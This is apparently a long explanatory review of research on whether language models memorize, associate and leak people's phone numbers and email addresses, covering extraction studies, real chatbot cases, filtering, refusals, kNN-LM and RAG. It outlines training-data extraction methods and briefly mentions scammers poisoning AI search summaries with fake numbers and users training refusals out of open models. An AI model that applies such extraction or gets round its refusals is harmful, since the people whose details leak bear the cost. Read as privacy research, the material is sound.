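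However, other people's pages can make a model more likely to give Doris's number when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, each with five varied biographies, and trained the model on questions about this group only. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies were still worded only one way, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. The added text had to be similar in form, as general text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English but did little to help it answer questions about the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li think the same effect occurs with real training data, which repeats many people's details in different words. The effect can only help with facts the model has stored, though, and the models in these experiments were trained on each biography far more often than a real model is trained on most private numbers.

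Including questions and answers in training from the start, instead of adding them at the end, also improves recall. With one biography per person, this raised accuracy to 86.6 percent. A developer who wants the model to recall the directory from its weights would therefore do well to mix questions about some employees with varied statements about all of them.

Even then, the model may be unable to give part of an identifier. Allen-Zhu and Li found in a companion study that a model could state a full birth date correctly and still fail when asked only for the year. The year always came after the month and day in the training text, so the model had learned to produce it only after writing them. A request for the last four digits of Doris's number might fail for the same reason, unless the model first writes out the whole number.

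### From the number back to the name

A model trained on "Doris Pettifer's phone number is 5550147392" may not be able to say whose number 5550147392 is. A reader could find the answer in a printed directory, but the search would be slow because the entries are in order of name.

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this with invented celebrities. They trained GPT-3 on sentences that gave a name first and a description second, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and on others that gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. When a question followed the order of training, the largest model's answer was exactly right 50.0 percent of the time for name-first facts and 96.7 percent for description-first facts. When the question reversed the order, it was exactly right 0.0 and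 0.1 percent of the time. For name-first facts, the right name was also no more probable given the description than a random name from the list.

Paraphrases didn't help here, although they helped greatly in the study of biographies, where the paraphrases and the questions both put the name before the details. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the reverse, giving the model an invented person's details and asking for the name. Accuracy was close to zero even after training on five shuffled biographies per person. It improved only when the training text put some of the details before the name.

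Berglund and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", its weights change to make B more likely after A. This may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but that training step does not reward adding information about A to its representation of B.

They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known celebrity 79 percent of the time, but when they gave it the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but didn't name him when given her name. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 was trained on, and its developer may have taught it to avoid some questions about individuals. But several Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

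Models can sometimes work out the answer indirectly. Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. No such intermediate step leads from a phone number to its owner's name. A developer can instead train the model in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse with names and similar strings kept intact. The models did far better on questions that asked for facts in the reverse order. For a directory, it may be enough to write each entry in both orders.

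The same failure can stop a model from giving a number when asked by name. If the only sentence a model has seen is "For tickets, ring 5550147392 and ask for Doris Pettifer", the number comes first, and a question that starts from Doris reverses the order the model was trained on. The failure also makes self-checks unreliable. If Doris types her number into a chatbot and it doesn't identify her, it might still give the number to a stranger who types her name.

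### Does weak association mean low risk?

Huang and colleagues concluded that an attacker had little chance of extracting a particular person's address, and called the models "relatively safe". To use memorization, an attacker needs the text that came before the address in training. The attacker can't get that text if it is private, and can usually read the address right after it if it is public. This is a good argument about using memorization to target a chosen person, but it doesn't cover addresses that come out by accident, as the researchers point out. It also holds only if association stays weak.

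The most direct test of whether it does is *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same three researchers and a colleague. It repeated the experiment on models with up to 20 billion parameters and added about 3,100 phone numbers. With the email header, accuracy rose from 1.21 percent at 2.7 billion parameters to 3.31 percent at 20 billion. Accuracy on the plain question about email addresses barely improved. The 6-billion-parameter model got five of 3,294 right, and the 20-billion-parameter model got one.

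The largest model gave the right phone number for 14 people (0.45 percent) after "the phone number of [name] is" and for 25 people (0.81 percent) after "call [name] at". These results are more worrying than their size suggests. Nobody can work out a phone number from a name, so almost all of the correct numbers must have come from the training data. Some may still be memorization, since people do write "call Doris at" in emails, and the researchers didn't check how many of the prompts matched the training text word for word.

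Shao and colleagues checked this for the email header and found that, of the 109 addresses the largest model got right, 40 appeared in the training data right after exactly the same header and name. They count the other 69 as association, although the 2022 study had taken the header's success mainly as a sign of memorization. Neither reading is fully convincing. Some of the 69 were probably good guesses from the person's name. An attacker would have to know or guess what the header looked like, but old email headers are hardly secret, so the line between text from the training data and text an attacker could write is less clear than the definitions suggest.

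The models connected names and identifiers more easily when the two appeared closer together and more often. Accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of joint appearances, so each equal gain took several times as many appearances as the last. Shao and colleagues advise people not to put their name and phone number side by side on a website, but this may be hard for tradespeople, such as plumbers, who need customers to call them.

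*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) found that larger models and models trained for longer recalled more personal identifiers verbatim when given the text that preceded them.

Still, a low success rate is an obstacle to an attacker. When prompted with "call [name] at", the largest model in the study by Shao and colleagues produced phone numbers for 2,124 people, but only about one in 85 was right. Either a stranger or Doris's colleague would probably reach somebody else by calling the number the model gave for her.

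The evidence is mixed on whether extra clues help a model recall personal data. In the Enron experiment, a known domain and examples mainly helped the model guess. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters on facts about 200 people, such as their occupation and birthplace. Adding up to four other true facts about the person consistently made the models worse at picking out the right answer. An earlier study by Nakka and colleagues, which Staufer cites, found that added facts made extraction more successful. Clues can let a model infer an answer it never stored, so any test of them needs a control for guessing.

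The wording of the question may matter more than the clues. Staufer tested each fact in 11 wordings, checking whether the models scored the true value above all 100 false ones. For facts about well-known people, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the true value first in every wording for 38.8 percent of the facts, and in at least one wording for more than 80 percent. These facts are easier than phone numbers, and choosing among 101 values is much easier than producing ten digits. Sensitivity to wording is a bigger obstacle for Doris's colleague, who asks once in whatever words come to mind, than for an attacker, who can try dozens of wordings and needs only one to work. However, the attacker may not be able to tell which of the answers is right.

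A developer who asks a model for Doris's number and gets nonsense also can't be sure that the model hasn't learned it. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, a tester who used only the list form would have concluded that the first copy knew none of the new capitals, although it could give more than 99 percent of them when prompted with different words. Staufer suggests that the more generous count may be closer to European data protection law, where the test is whether someone could retrieve the data by means they are reasonably likely to use.

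## How much personal data trained models give away

Estimates of how much personal data a trained model gives away range from almost nothing to nearly a quarter of the personal details in its training data. The highest estimates are for models that researchers trained further on a small collection of documents, and the lowest are for models trained on a huge web crawl that included each person's details.

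### Early measurements

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce parts of its training text. They generated a large amount of text with the model, picked out the passages that looked most likely to be memorized and checked them against the training data. Hundreds matched word for word, and some of these contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Because the team looked for the most likely leaks, its results don't measure how often the model would reveal an ordinary person's number.

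Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, measured leakage after fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more specialised set of text. A company might fine-tune a public model on its own emails so that it completes them better. The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the Enron emails and reviews of healthcare facilities.

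They then let each model freely generate about 4 million tokens. After fine-tuning on the court cases, a model with 774 million parameters reproduced 23 percent of the personal details in them, and 30 percent of the details it produced were real. The same model reproduced about 14 percent of the details in the reviews and 7 percent of those in the emails. These figures seem to be for people's names, because Lukas and colleagues discuss phone numbers and email addresses separately. They report that a version trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, never produced a real phone number from the Enron emails. It did produce some real email addresses about as long in tokens as the phone numbers, but email addresses usually resemble their owners' names.

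An attacker who already has a list of candidates can recover more personal data. When the researchers hid names in court documents and used the model to restore them from the surrounding text, they got the right name 18 percent of the time. With a list of 100 candidates that included the right name, they succeeded 70 percent of the time. Picking one of 100 candidates takes about 6.6 bits of information, a fifth of the amount in a random ten-digit phone number. A model that has learned Doris Pettifer's number too weakly to recite it might therefore still help someone pick it from a short list.

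Some correct answers could have been guesses. If an email greets someone whose name is hidden and then praises the website johndoe.com, a model can suggest John Doe without having memorized the email. Lukas and colleagues therefore left out every detail that the public GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning. The remaining leaks are hard to explain unless the model memorized the documents.

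### Two studies from 2026

Most people's personal details reach a model through its initial training on web text, where they are a tiny part of the text. Two studies from 2026 measured how much of this data models leak and got very different results.

Subramani and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, on 483 identifiers from the Pile, the public text collection Pythia was trained on. They gave each model up to 80 of the tokens that preceded an identifier and checked whether it reproduced the identifier exactly under greedy decoding. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6 percent of the identifiers, and the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7 percent.

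The overall rate overstates how often the models reproduce phone numbers. The percentages that Subramani and colleagues give for each type imply that the sample contained 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and 142 North American phone numbers. The largest model reproduced 42 of the email addresses, 18 of the IP addresses and six of the phone numbers. The rate for phone numbers was therefore 4.2 percent, but with only six successes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 9 percent.

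Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, but phone numbers showed no clear trend with model size. Each model reproduced between one and three of the 61 phone numbers that had no country code. The models reproduced area codes, which can reveal roughly where someone lives, about five times as often as whole numbers.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual mGPT models on nearly 49,000 web passages in 32 languages. Each passage contained an email address, a phone number and the name of the person they apparently belonged to. When prompted with the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers. In almost all of these cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer.

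| | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | mGPT, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The Pile | mC4, a multilingual web crawl |
| Length of prompt | up to 80 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Email addresses reproduced | 42 of 214 (19.6%) | 527 (1.08%) |
| Phone numbers reproduced | 6 of 142 (4.2%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Control for clues in the prompt | none | overlap measure and unseen passages |

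### Clues in the prompt

Suppose a choir's web page reads "Doris Pettifer, fax 5550147393, phone" and a model continues with 5550147392, her real number. The model may have copied the fax number and changed the last digit, so the match doesn't prove that it memorised her phone number. This would be a sensible guess, because organisations often have consecutive numbers. Even choosing the last digit at random would give the right number one time in ten, compared with one in ten billion for guessing all ten digits at random without the fax number.

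Luo and colleagues measure such clues as follows:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters found in both the prompt and the identifier ÷ length of the identifier

For phone numbers, overlap is measured on the digits alone. The longest run of digits that Doris's fax and phone numbers share is 555014739, which is nine digits out of ten, so the overlap is 0.9. The average overlap was 0.85 for the phone numbers that the largest model got right and 0.18 for those it got wrong.

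For email addresses, they calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ and for the domain, leaving out endings such as ".com", then average the two, weighted by length. If the prompt is "Write to Doris Pettifer at" and the address is doris.pettifer@gmail.com, all 13 letters of the first part appear in the prompt. Only one letter of "gmail" counts, because no two neighbouring letters of it appear together in the prompt. The overlap is (13 + 1) / 18, or about 0.78.

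Luo and colleagues then recalculated the success rate using only prompts with an overlap below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5, the rate for email addresses was close to zero. Almost all the correct phone numbers appeared only when the limit was as high as 0.9. When they read through the successes, they found that many of the prompts contained a fax number or an extension that differed from the answer by a digit or two. French passages, which had many such near-duplicates, accounted for 59 of the largest model's 118 correct phone numbers.

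The measure can miss a strong clue. If Doris's fax number were 5550247392, it would still differ from her phone number by only one digit, but because that digit is in the middle, the longest shared run would be 47392 and the overlap would be only 0.5. The measure therefore counts some easy guesses as hard ones, so the true success rate without clues may be even lower than the low rates reported.

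Even when the prompt contains a strong clue, such as a similar fax number, the model might have memorized the phone number rather than guessed it. To test this, Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 passages from outside the training data and checked that the training data contained none of their email addresses. At each level of overlap, the model did about as well on these passages as on those from its training data. If memorization had contributed much, the model should have done better on the training passages. This comparison is better evidence for guessing than the overlap figures alone.

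The models had probably memorized a very few of the tens of thousands of phone numbers tested. Luo and colleagues write that correct phone numbers occurred only with strong clues, but their results for individual languages include exceptions. The largest model reproduced an English number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with an overlap of 0.33, and a smaller model reproduced a Lithuanian number with no overlap. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in such cases. These may be widely published numbers, such as a company's switchboard.

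When the researchers gave only a name, none of the three models produced a correct phone number in any language. The largest model got a few right when the prompt also included the person's email address, but each of those email addresses contained the phone number's digits. Shao and colleagues found a slightly higher rate for phone numbers in the Enron emails. Office emails may repeat a number under every message its owner sends, while a web page may give it only once.

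Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 2,074 real ones, about 0.28 percent of the numbers it generated. The researchers call this leakage negligible, which is true for an attacker who wants a particular person's number and can't tell which numbers are real. But the model gave one real number for roughly every 300 responses, and a popular chatbot gives many responses. The model may have made up some of these numbers and matched real lines by chance, but calls to them would still reach real people.

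### Why the rates differ

Pythia's success rate was about 18 times mGPT's for both email addresses and phone numbers. Luo and colleagues' control for clues can't explain this gap, because 1.08 and 0.23 percent are the rates before they applied it, and excluding the prompts with strong clues widens the gap. The larger mGPT model and the slightly longer prompts should have narrowed it.

The training text probably explains much of the difference. The Enron emails are one of the 22 collections in the Pile, and a model has far more chances to learn an address that appears under hundreds of messages than one that appears on a single web page. Pythia was also trained mainly on English text, while the two larger mGPT models were trained on 61 languages. Neither study breaks down its rates by how often each identifier appeared, so the effect of repetition here is still a well-supported guess.

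The two studies also chose their identifiers differently. Subramani and colleagues counted any genuine email address or phone number, presumably including support addresses that companies print on every page. Luo and colleagues kept only passages where they could link the details to one person's name, which is closer to the case of Doris, whose number appears on a choir's website. Luo and colleagues also limited the model's output to 15 tokens, which may have cut off some long addresses.

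Some of Pythia's successes were probably guesses or copies. Subramani and colleagues did not check whether the preceding text contained a similar number, the owner's name or the same address. If such clues were as common in the Pile as in Luo and colleagues' passages, Pythia could have produced most of the 42 email addresses without memorizing them. The six phone numbers are harder to explain this way, unless a similar number appeared nearby.

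Subramani and colleagues' results support the claim that a model can complete a familiar passage with the right identifier, and that larger models do this more often for email addresses. The results don't show that 13.6 percent of the identifiers in the Pile are at risk, because the researchers sampled five categories of text separately, which doesn't represent the whole collection, and because a stranger would usually need the original page to write the prompt. Luo and colleagues' results support counting a correct answer in such tests as a leak only if the model could not have worked it out.

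Their conclusion doesn't extend to fine-tuned models, which they did not test and which can give very different results on a test called membership inference. The test tries to tell passages in the training data from similar passages that were not, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For mGPT, eight versions of the test scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on average. Lukas and colleagues scored 0.96 with another version on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on the court cases. The methods differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the mGPT results offer little reassurance to a company that fine-tunes a model on its staff directory.

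### Real numbers from commercial chatbots

The developers of Pythia and mGPT used public training data, so researchers can check whether a phone number was in it. Neither model resembles a current commercial chatbot, which is usually much larger, often searches the web and is trained to refuse some requests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), but OpenAI has replaced the model behind it several times since. Much of what people know about leaks from 2026 products comes from complaints by those who received calls as a result.

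In May 2026 the journalist Eileen Guo described several such complaints in *MIT Technology Review*. Novak, whose test of five chatbots followed her article, retells the case of a software developer in Israel who began to get customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Guo's article also covered research at the University of Washington, which the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab describes in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) as ongoing work by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. This is a different danger, because someone may be looking for a particular person on purpose, whereas the developer's callers reached him by mistake while trying to contact a company.

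*AI gave me your number* (Cuthbertson, 2026) reports a similar case from the same month. For more than a month, one person received calls from strangers who had all found the number through Google's AI. They wanted anything from legal advice to help after locking themselves out of their homes.

The calls to Fernando, the Spanish engineer, followed the same pattern. *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) reports that callers were also trying to reach beauty clinics and shops that sell blinds. According to Radar Digital, Fernando worries most about not knowing who else might get his number, or which services and activities people might connect him with.

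The model may have memorized each of these numbers from training text, it may have generated digits that happen to match someone's number, or the chatbot may have fetched the number from a web page during the conversation. The answer looks the same to the user in all three cases, but some checks can help tell them apart.

| Check | Memorized | Invented | Fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again with web search switched off | The number may come back | The number may come back | The number should disappear |
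| Look at the pages the chatbot read | None contains the number | None contains the number | At least one contains it |
| Search the training data | The number is there | The number is usually absent | The number may or may not be there |
| Ask about unrelated businesses | The number should mostly stay with the business or trade it appeared beside | The same favoured digits may recur | The number depends on the pages found |

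No single check settles whether a model memorized a phone number. A chatbot may give a different number the second time because it picks tokens at random, so someone would need to repeat each question many times. A number can also be in the training data without having influenced the answer. The strongest evidence would be that the model, without web search, gives the number a far higher probability than similar numbers, and that a training document links the number to the business in question. Outsiders can check both with Pythia but not with Gemini or ChatGPT, whose developers keep the training data private.

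Novak's old phone number and address are the clearest case of fetching, because ChatGPT had apparently found them in a PDF from 2016. The known facts about the developer in Israel and the person in Cuthbertson's report fit more than one explanation. Novak writes that people generally assume the numbers come from training data. That is plausible, but a call from a confused customer doesn't show where the chatbot got the number.

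At least two chatbot conversations gave Fernando's number, and probably several more did. Spanish phone numbers have nine digits, so 100 million possible numbers start with 6, as many Spanish mobile numbers do. If a model invented numbers evenly at random from these, any two conversations would have a 1 in 100 million chance of giving the same one. It is therefore practically impossible that Fernando's number was invented this way, independently in each conversation.

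A model might still tend to invent the same number, as José Hernández-Orallo suggested. The variety of businesses fits this idea, because a number memorized from one old shop's page should come up mainly for that shop or similar ones, and a pharmacy has little in common with a bicycle shop. But a memorized number could also have appeared beside many businesses in the training data, for example because a web designer left it in a template that dozens of shops used. The variety is therefore stronger evidence against a single old listing as the source than against memorization in general.

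Google's reply to the Spanish newspaper *El País* mentioned a possible hallucination, which could mean either that the model made up the digits or that it attached a real number to the wrong business. Rueda prefers the second explanation and suggests that Fernando's number once appeared in an advertisement or a forum, but offers no evidence. Rueda also says that small, fast models such as Gemini Flash are more likely to fill gaps with invented details. This fits the finding by Li and by Smith and colleagues that smaller models recall fewer rare facts, though neither study tested phone numbers.

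A fetched number can also be wrong. Rueda reports that Linda Petrini, the AI safety researcher, told *El País* that Google's AI summaries had sometimes shown fake customer service numbers that scammers had put on the web. The system copies such a number correctly, but the caller still reaches a scammer. Cuthbertson describes criminals who exploit chatbots through this kind of "poisoning". Checking that a number appears on a web page would catch most numbers that a model made up, but not the fake ones that scammers posted.

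### Removing identifiers before training

A developer can try to remove personal identifiers from the training text. Lukas and colleagues did this with software that labels names, places and other details. They replaced 21 kinds of detail in the court cases with a placeholder before fine-tuning, then repeated their attacks.

| Result for the court cases | Original text | Identifiers removed |
|---|---|---|
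| Share of details that came out in free writing | 23% | 0% |
| Hidden names restored | 18% | 0% |
| Right choice from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
| Perplexity on new text | 9 | 16 |

Leakage almost disappeared, but the table understates what remained because the researchers used the same software to remove identifiers and to look for leaks. A name that the software failed to recognise stayed in the training text and also went uncounted when the model produced it. Lukas and colleagues cite a study in which similar software found between 84 and 93 percent of identifiers after training on hand-labelled examples, and 77 percent without that training. In hospital records, another program found 97 percent of names but only 80 percent of care unit numbers. A filter that found 80 percent of phone numbers would leave 2,000 of the directory's 10,000 in the training text.

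Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between nine equally likely tokens. The rise to 16 is large, but most of it seems to come from the model's failure to predict names and other details in the test text, which is what the filter is meant to cause. When the researchers left the training text alone and masked the identifiers in the model's output instead, perplexity still rose to 14. A filter that removed only phone numbers and home addresses would probably raise perplexity much less.

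According to Subramani and colleagues, such software is too slow for collections the size of the Pile, and developers mostly rely on pattern matching. Patterns work fairly well for email addresses. Subramani and colleagues' improved filter flagged about 16.4 million strings in the Pile as email addresses, and they estimate that 12.6 million of them were. The filter also flagged about 1.28 million strings as North American phone numbers without a country code, but only an estimated 278,000 of them were phone numbers.

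The other million or so include part numbers, book numbers and other strings of digits. One example is 2147483647, the largest standard integer in many computer programs, which looks like a phone number because it has ten digits and starts with 214, a Dallas area code. A developer who deletes everything that looks like a phone number therefore damages several harmless passages for each real number removed. An earlier filter was even less accurate. Almost none of the phone numbers it flagged were real, yet the developers of Dolma, the training data for the open model OLMo, used it to remove personal information.

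Subramani and colleagues still recommend aggressive filtering. They measured how many flagged strings were real identifiers, but leakage depends on how many real identifiers the filter missed, which they didn't measure. For instance, a pattern for North American numbers won't catch a Spanish mobile number, and no pattern for digits will catch a number written out in words.

Filtering out phone numbers removes little that was useful, because Doris's colleague could hardly ever have got her number from the model's weights. It mainly disadvantages businesses that want a chatbot to know their numbers, and they could put those numbers somewhere the chatbot can look them up.

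### Removing duplicates

Developers often remove repeated documents as well, mainly to avoid wasting training time. This should also reduce leakage, because models are more likely to memorize repeated text. In the fine-tuned models that Lukas and colleagues studied, a detail that appeared twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often. If a page with Doris's number appeared on 50 websites and the same pattern held, removing 49 of the copies would cut the leakage of her number to about a fiftieth.

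The benefit may be larger in models trained from scratch. Lukas and colleagues cite work by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models reproduced repeated passages disproportionately often. But that work covered all kinds of text, so the two results may not conflict.

Removing duplicate pages doesn't remove a number that appears on many different pages. If Doris's number is at the bottom of 300 emails about different subjects, none of the emails are duplicates, so the number stays in all of them. A developer would have to look for repeated identifiers rather than repeated documents. Even removing those repeats may not prevent every leak, because Lukas and colleagues saw their ordinary fine-tuned models give out details that had appeared only once.

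### Refusals

A chatbot can also refuse to give out a number it has memorized or found. A company can add refusals to an existing model, which is quicker than changing the training data. Companies use refusals to different degrees. Novak found that ChatGPT answered a request that four other chatbots refused.

A refusal leaves the weights unchanged. If the model has memorized the number, it may still output it in response to a request that the chatbot doesn't recognise as one for personal data. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also remove the refusals by training it further.

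Refusals would not have helped Fernando much. The woman with the late order asked for a pharmacy's WhatsApp number, a legitimate request, and Pérez Colomé reports that Gemini gave Fernando's number as the answer. A rule against giving out private people's numbers works only if the system can identify the number as private, and nothing in the question or the nine digits of the answer indicated that it was.

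Blocking particular digits would be more effective in his case. Petrini says that Fernando can ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, according to Radar Digital. If the companies then stopped their chatbots from printing those nine digits, the block would work whether the models had memorized the number or invented it. However, the companies would have to keep Fernando's number on a list, and numbers would be added only after someone had received unwanted calls.

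A chatbot could instead give a business's phone number only when it has just found the number in a source, and otherwise say that it doesn't have the number. This would stop most invented numbers from reaching anyone, but it would also hold back the correct numbers the chatbot has memorised, which mostly belong to large organisations and are easy to look up. It would not have kept Novak's old address private, because ChatGPT apparently had a source for it.

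## How retrieval puts a stored record into an answer

A model that never learned Doris Pettifer's phone number can still give it correctly if a program looks it up while the model is answering. A kNN-LM searches its datastore before every token, while a RAG system usually searches once, before the model writes anything. Either way, the digits come from a stored record, so the answer's accuracy depends on whether the record is correct and whether the search finds the right one.

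### A kNN-LM, step by step

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the kNN-LM as an addition to an existing language model, which needs no further training. A developer builds the datastore once, in step 1, and the system repeats steps 2 to 5 for every token it generates:

1. Run the model over the text that will go into the datastore. At each token, save the model's hidden state as a key and the token that comes next as its value. If each digit is one token, "Doris Pettifer's phone number is 5550147392" produces, among other pairs, a key for "Doris Pettifer's phone number is 55501" with the value 4.
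2. While answering, take the hidden state for the text so far and find the k stored keys nearest to it.
3. Give each of these neighbours a weight of exp(−d/τ). Here d is the neighbour's distance, and τ, the temperature, controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. For each token, add up the weights of the neighbours that hold it and divide by the total weight of all k neighbours. The result is p_kNN, the datastore's probability for that token. A token that no neighbour holds gets zero.
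5. Mix this with p_LM, the model's own probability for the token:

p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the system uses only the model's prediction, and at 1 it uses only the datastore's. Khandelwal and colleagues used the 1,024 nearest keys and no temperature, which is the same as setting τ to 1. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) added the temperature in its version.

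Suppose the model has written "Doris Pettifer's phone number is 55501" and the next digit of her number is 4. The system looks up three neighbours, with the temperature set to 1. Two come from stored pages that give Doris's number, and the third comes from another employee's entry.

| Distance | Digit stored | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.368 | 70.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.135 | 26.0% |
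| 4 | 7 | 0.018 | 3.5% |

The datastore therefore gives the digit 4 a probability of about 0.965. The model has never learned the number, so it gives every digit a probability of 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the mixture gives 4 a probability of 0.5 × 0.965 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.53.

Greedy decoding will always output the 4, because no other digit can have a probability above 0.47. If the probabilities are the same for the remaining digits, it will get the whole number right every time. A chatbot that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would get seven such digits right only about 1.2 percent of the time. The model alone would succeed once in ten million attempts, but 1.2 percent is still too low to help a colleague who wants to ring Doris. Even with λ at 1, random picking would get all seven right only about 78 percent of the time. A system that supplies phone numbers this way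 should use greedy decoding, at least for the digits.

Greedy decoding can also fail if λ is low. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best when the datastore held the model's own training text, and 0.65 when it held a different kind of text. At 0.25, greedy decoding in this example would choose a wrong digit if the model alone gave that digit a probability more than about 32 percentage points higher than it gave the 4.

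The probability also depends on the number of neighbours and the temperature. Suppose the search returns 1,021 more neighbours, all at distance 10 and holding random digits from other people's numbers. At a temperature of 1 they have little effect, and the datastore still gives the 4 a probability of 0.89. At a temperature of 10 there are enough of them to outweigh Doris's two entries, and the probability falls to about 0.10, no better than a random guess. Real distances have a different scale, so these temperatures are not a guide for an actual system. But a developer who tunes the settings on ordinary text, where blending many neighbours helps, may choose settings that give a single record too little weight.

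### Rare facts in a kNN-LM

Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model with 247 million parameters on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, then gave it a datastore of about 3 billion tokens. The model's perplexity on new articles fell from 19.59 to 13.73. The same kind of model trained on all 3 billion tokens reached 15.17, so looking the text up worked better than training on it.

They also examined individual predictions and found that the datastore helped most with names, facts and sentences that closely resembled a stored one. In one example, the text dated U2's PopMart Tour "1997—" and the next token was 1998. The model gave that token a probability of 0.503 and the datastore gave it 0.959, nearly all from one stored passage about the same tour. To test whether memorizing text in a model's weights would help as much, they trained another model until it could predict every token of its training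 text. Mixing in that model's predictions improved the original's perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

Nishida and colleagues directly tested whether a kNN-LM is good at rare facts in general, which a handful of examples can't show. They used GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with a datastore of about 117 million tokens from Wikipedia, and chose test articles with many rare tokens. The datastore still improved overall perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68, but the gain came from common tokens. For tokens that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the datastore gave the right token a lower probability on average than the model did alone. "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, appeared six times. Where it was the right token, the model gave it an average probability of 0.320, and the datastore gave it only 0.029.

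The search often failed to find rare tokens. When the right token appeared fewer than ten times in the datastore, it was missing from the 1,024 nearest neighbours more than half the time. Nishida and colleagues found that a rare token's keys tend to be scattered, with other tokens' keys in between. Compressing the keys to save memory also distorted rare tokens' keys more than those of other tokens.

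These results don't carry over directly to phone numbers, because digits are among the most common tokens. Only the text before Doris's number is rare. Nishida and colleagues also looked at rare preceding text and found no particular benefit from the datastore there either. However, their test articles were not in the datastore, so it probably lacked the relevant fact in most cases, whereas a directory contains the number. A datastore for 10,000 people has only about 200,000 tokens, so it is also small enough to search without compressing the keys.

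In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions, which consists of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. An ordinary datastore of 610 million tokens changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. They then built a datastore that was closer to the directory case because it included the test questions and their answers, so the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy rose from 23.6 to 46.4 percent, which means the models still answered more than half the questions wrong.

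The weight of the datastore may be part of the reason, since Geng and colleagues generally set λ between 0.1 and 0.3. They also found that the search matched the wording of a text better than its meaning. When asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson was older, the model alone correctly answered Terry Richardson. With the datastore it answered "Terry Gilliam", because the neighbours came from passages about the film director. A directory could easily cause the same mistake, because its 10,000 entries all have the same wording. When the model reaches the sixth digit, only a name several tokens back identifies Doris's entry as the right one.

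### RAG, from document to answer

In RAG, a program first splits long documents into pieces short enough to search and to fit in a prompt. A directory splits easily into one entry per person, but a web page can split badly. If the choir's page reads "Doris Pettifer is our secretary. Her number is 5550147392", a program that splits it into sentences stores the number without a name. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) traces some wrong answers to this problem. The search finds the right sentence, but the model can't tell whom the pronoun refers to. The paper proposes having a language model identify the subject of each passage beforehand and putting that name in front of every sentence the search returns.

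Then, before any questions arrive, the program indexes the pieces, usually by computing an embedding for each one. When someone asks for Doris Pettifer's phone number, the program computes an embedding of the question and looks for the most similar embeddings in the index. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program inserts the best few pieces, often five or ten, in the prompt with the question. A sample prompt in *GraphER* (2026) instructs the model to answer only from the inserted text and to say when that text doesn't contain enough information. Developers can also train a model to request the search.

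Finally, the model copies the number. With Doris's entry in a short prompt, the model is close to certain to predict each digit correctly. If each correct digit has a probability of 99.9 percent, even a chatbot that samples its tokens would get all ten right about 99 percent of the time. For identifiers, RAG's main advantage over the kNN-LM is that the whole record, including the name, is in the prompt, so the model doesn't depend on ten separate searches. Copying becomes less reliable in some very long prompts.

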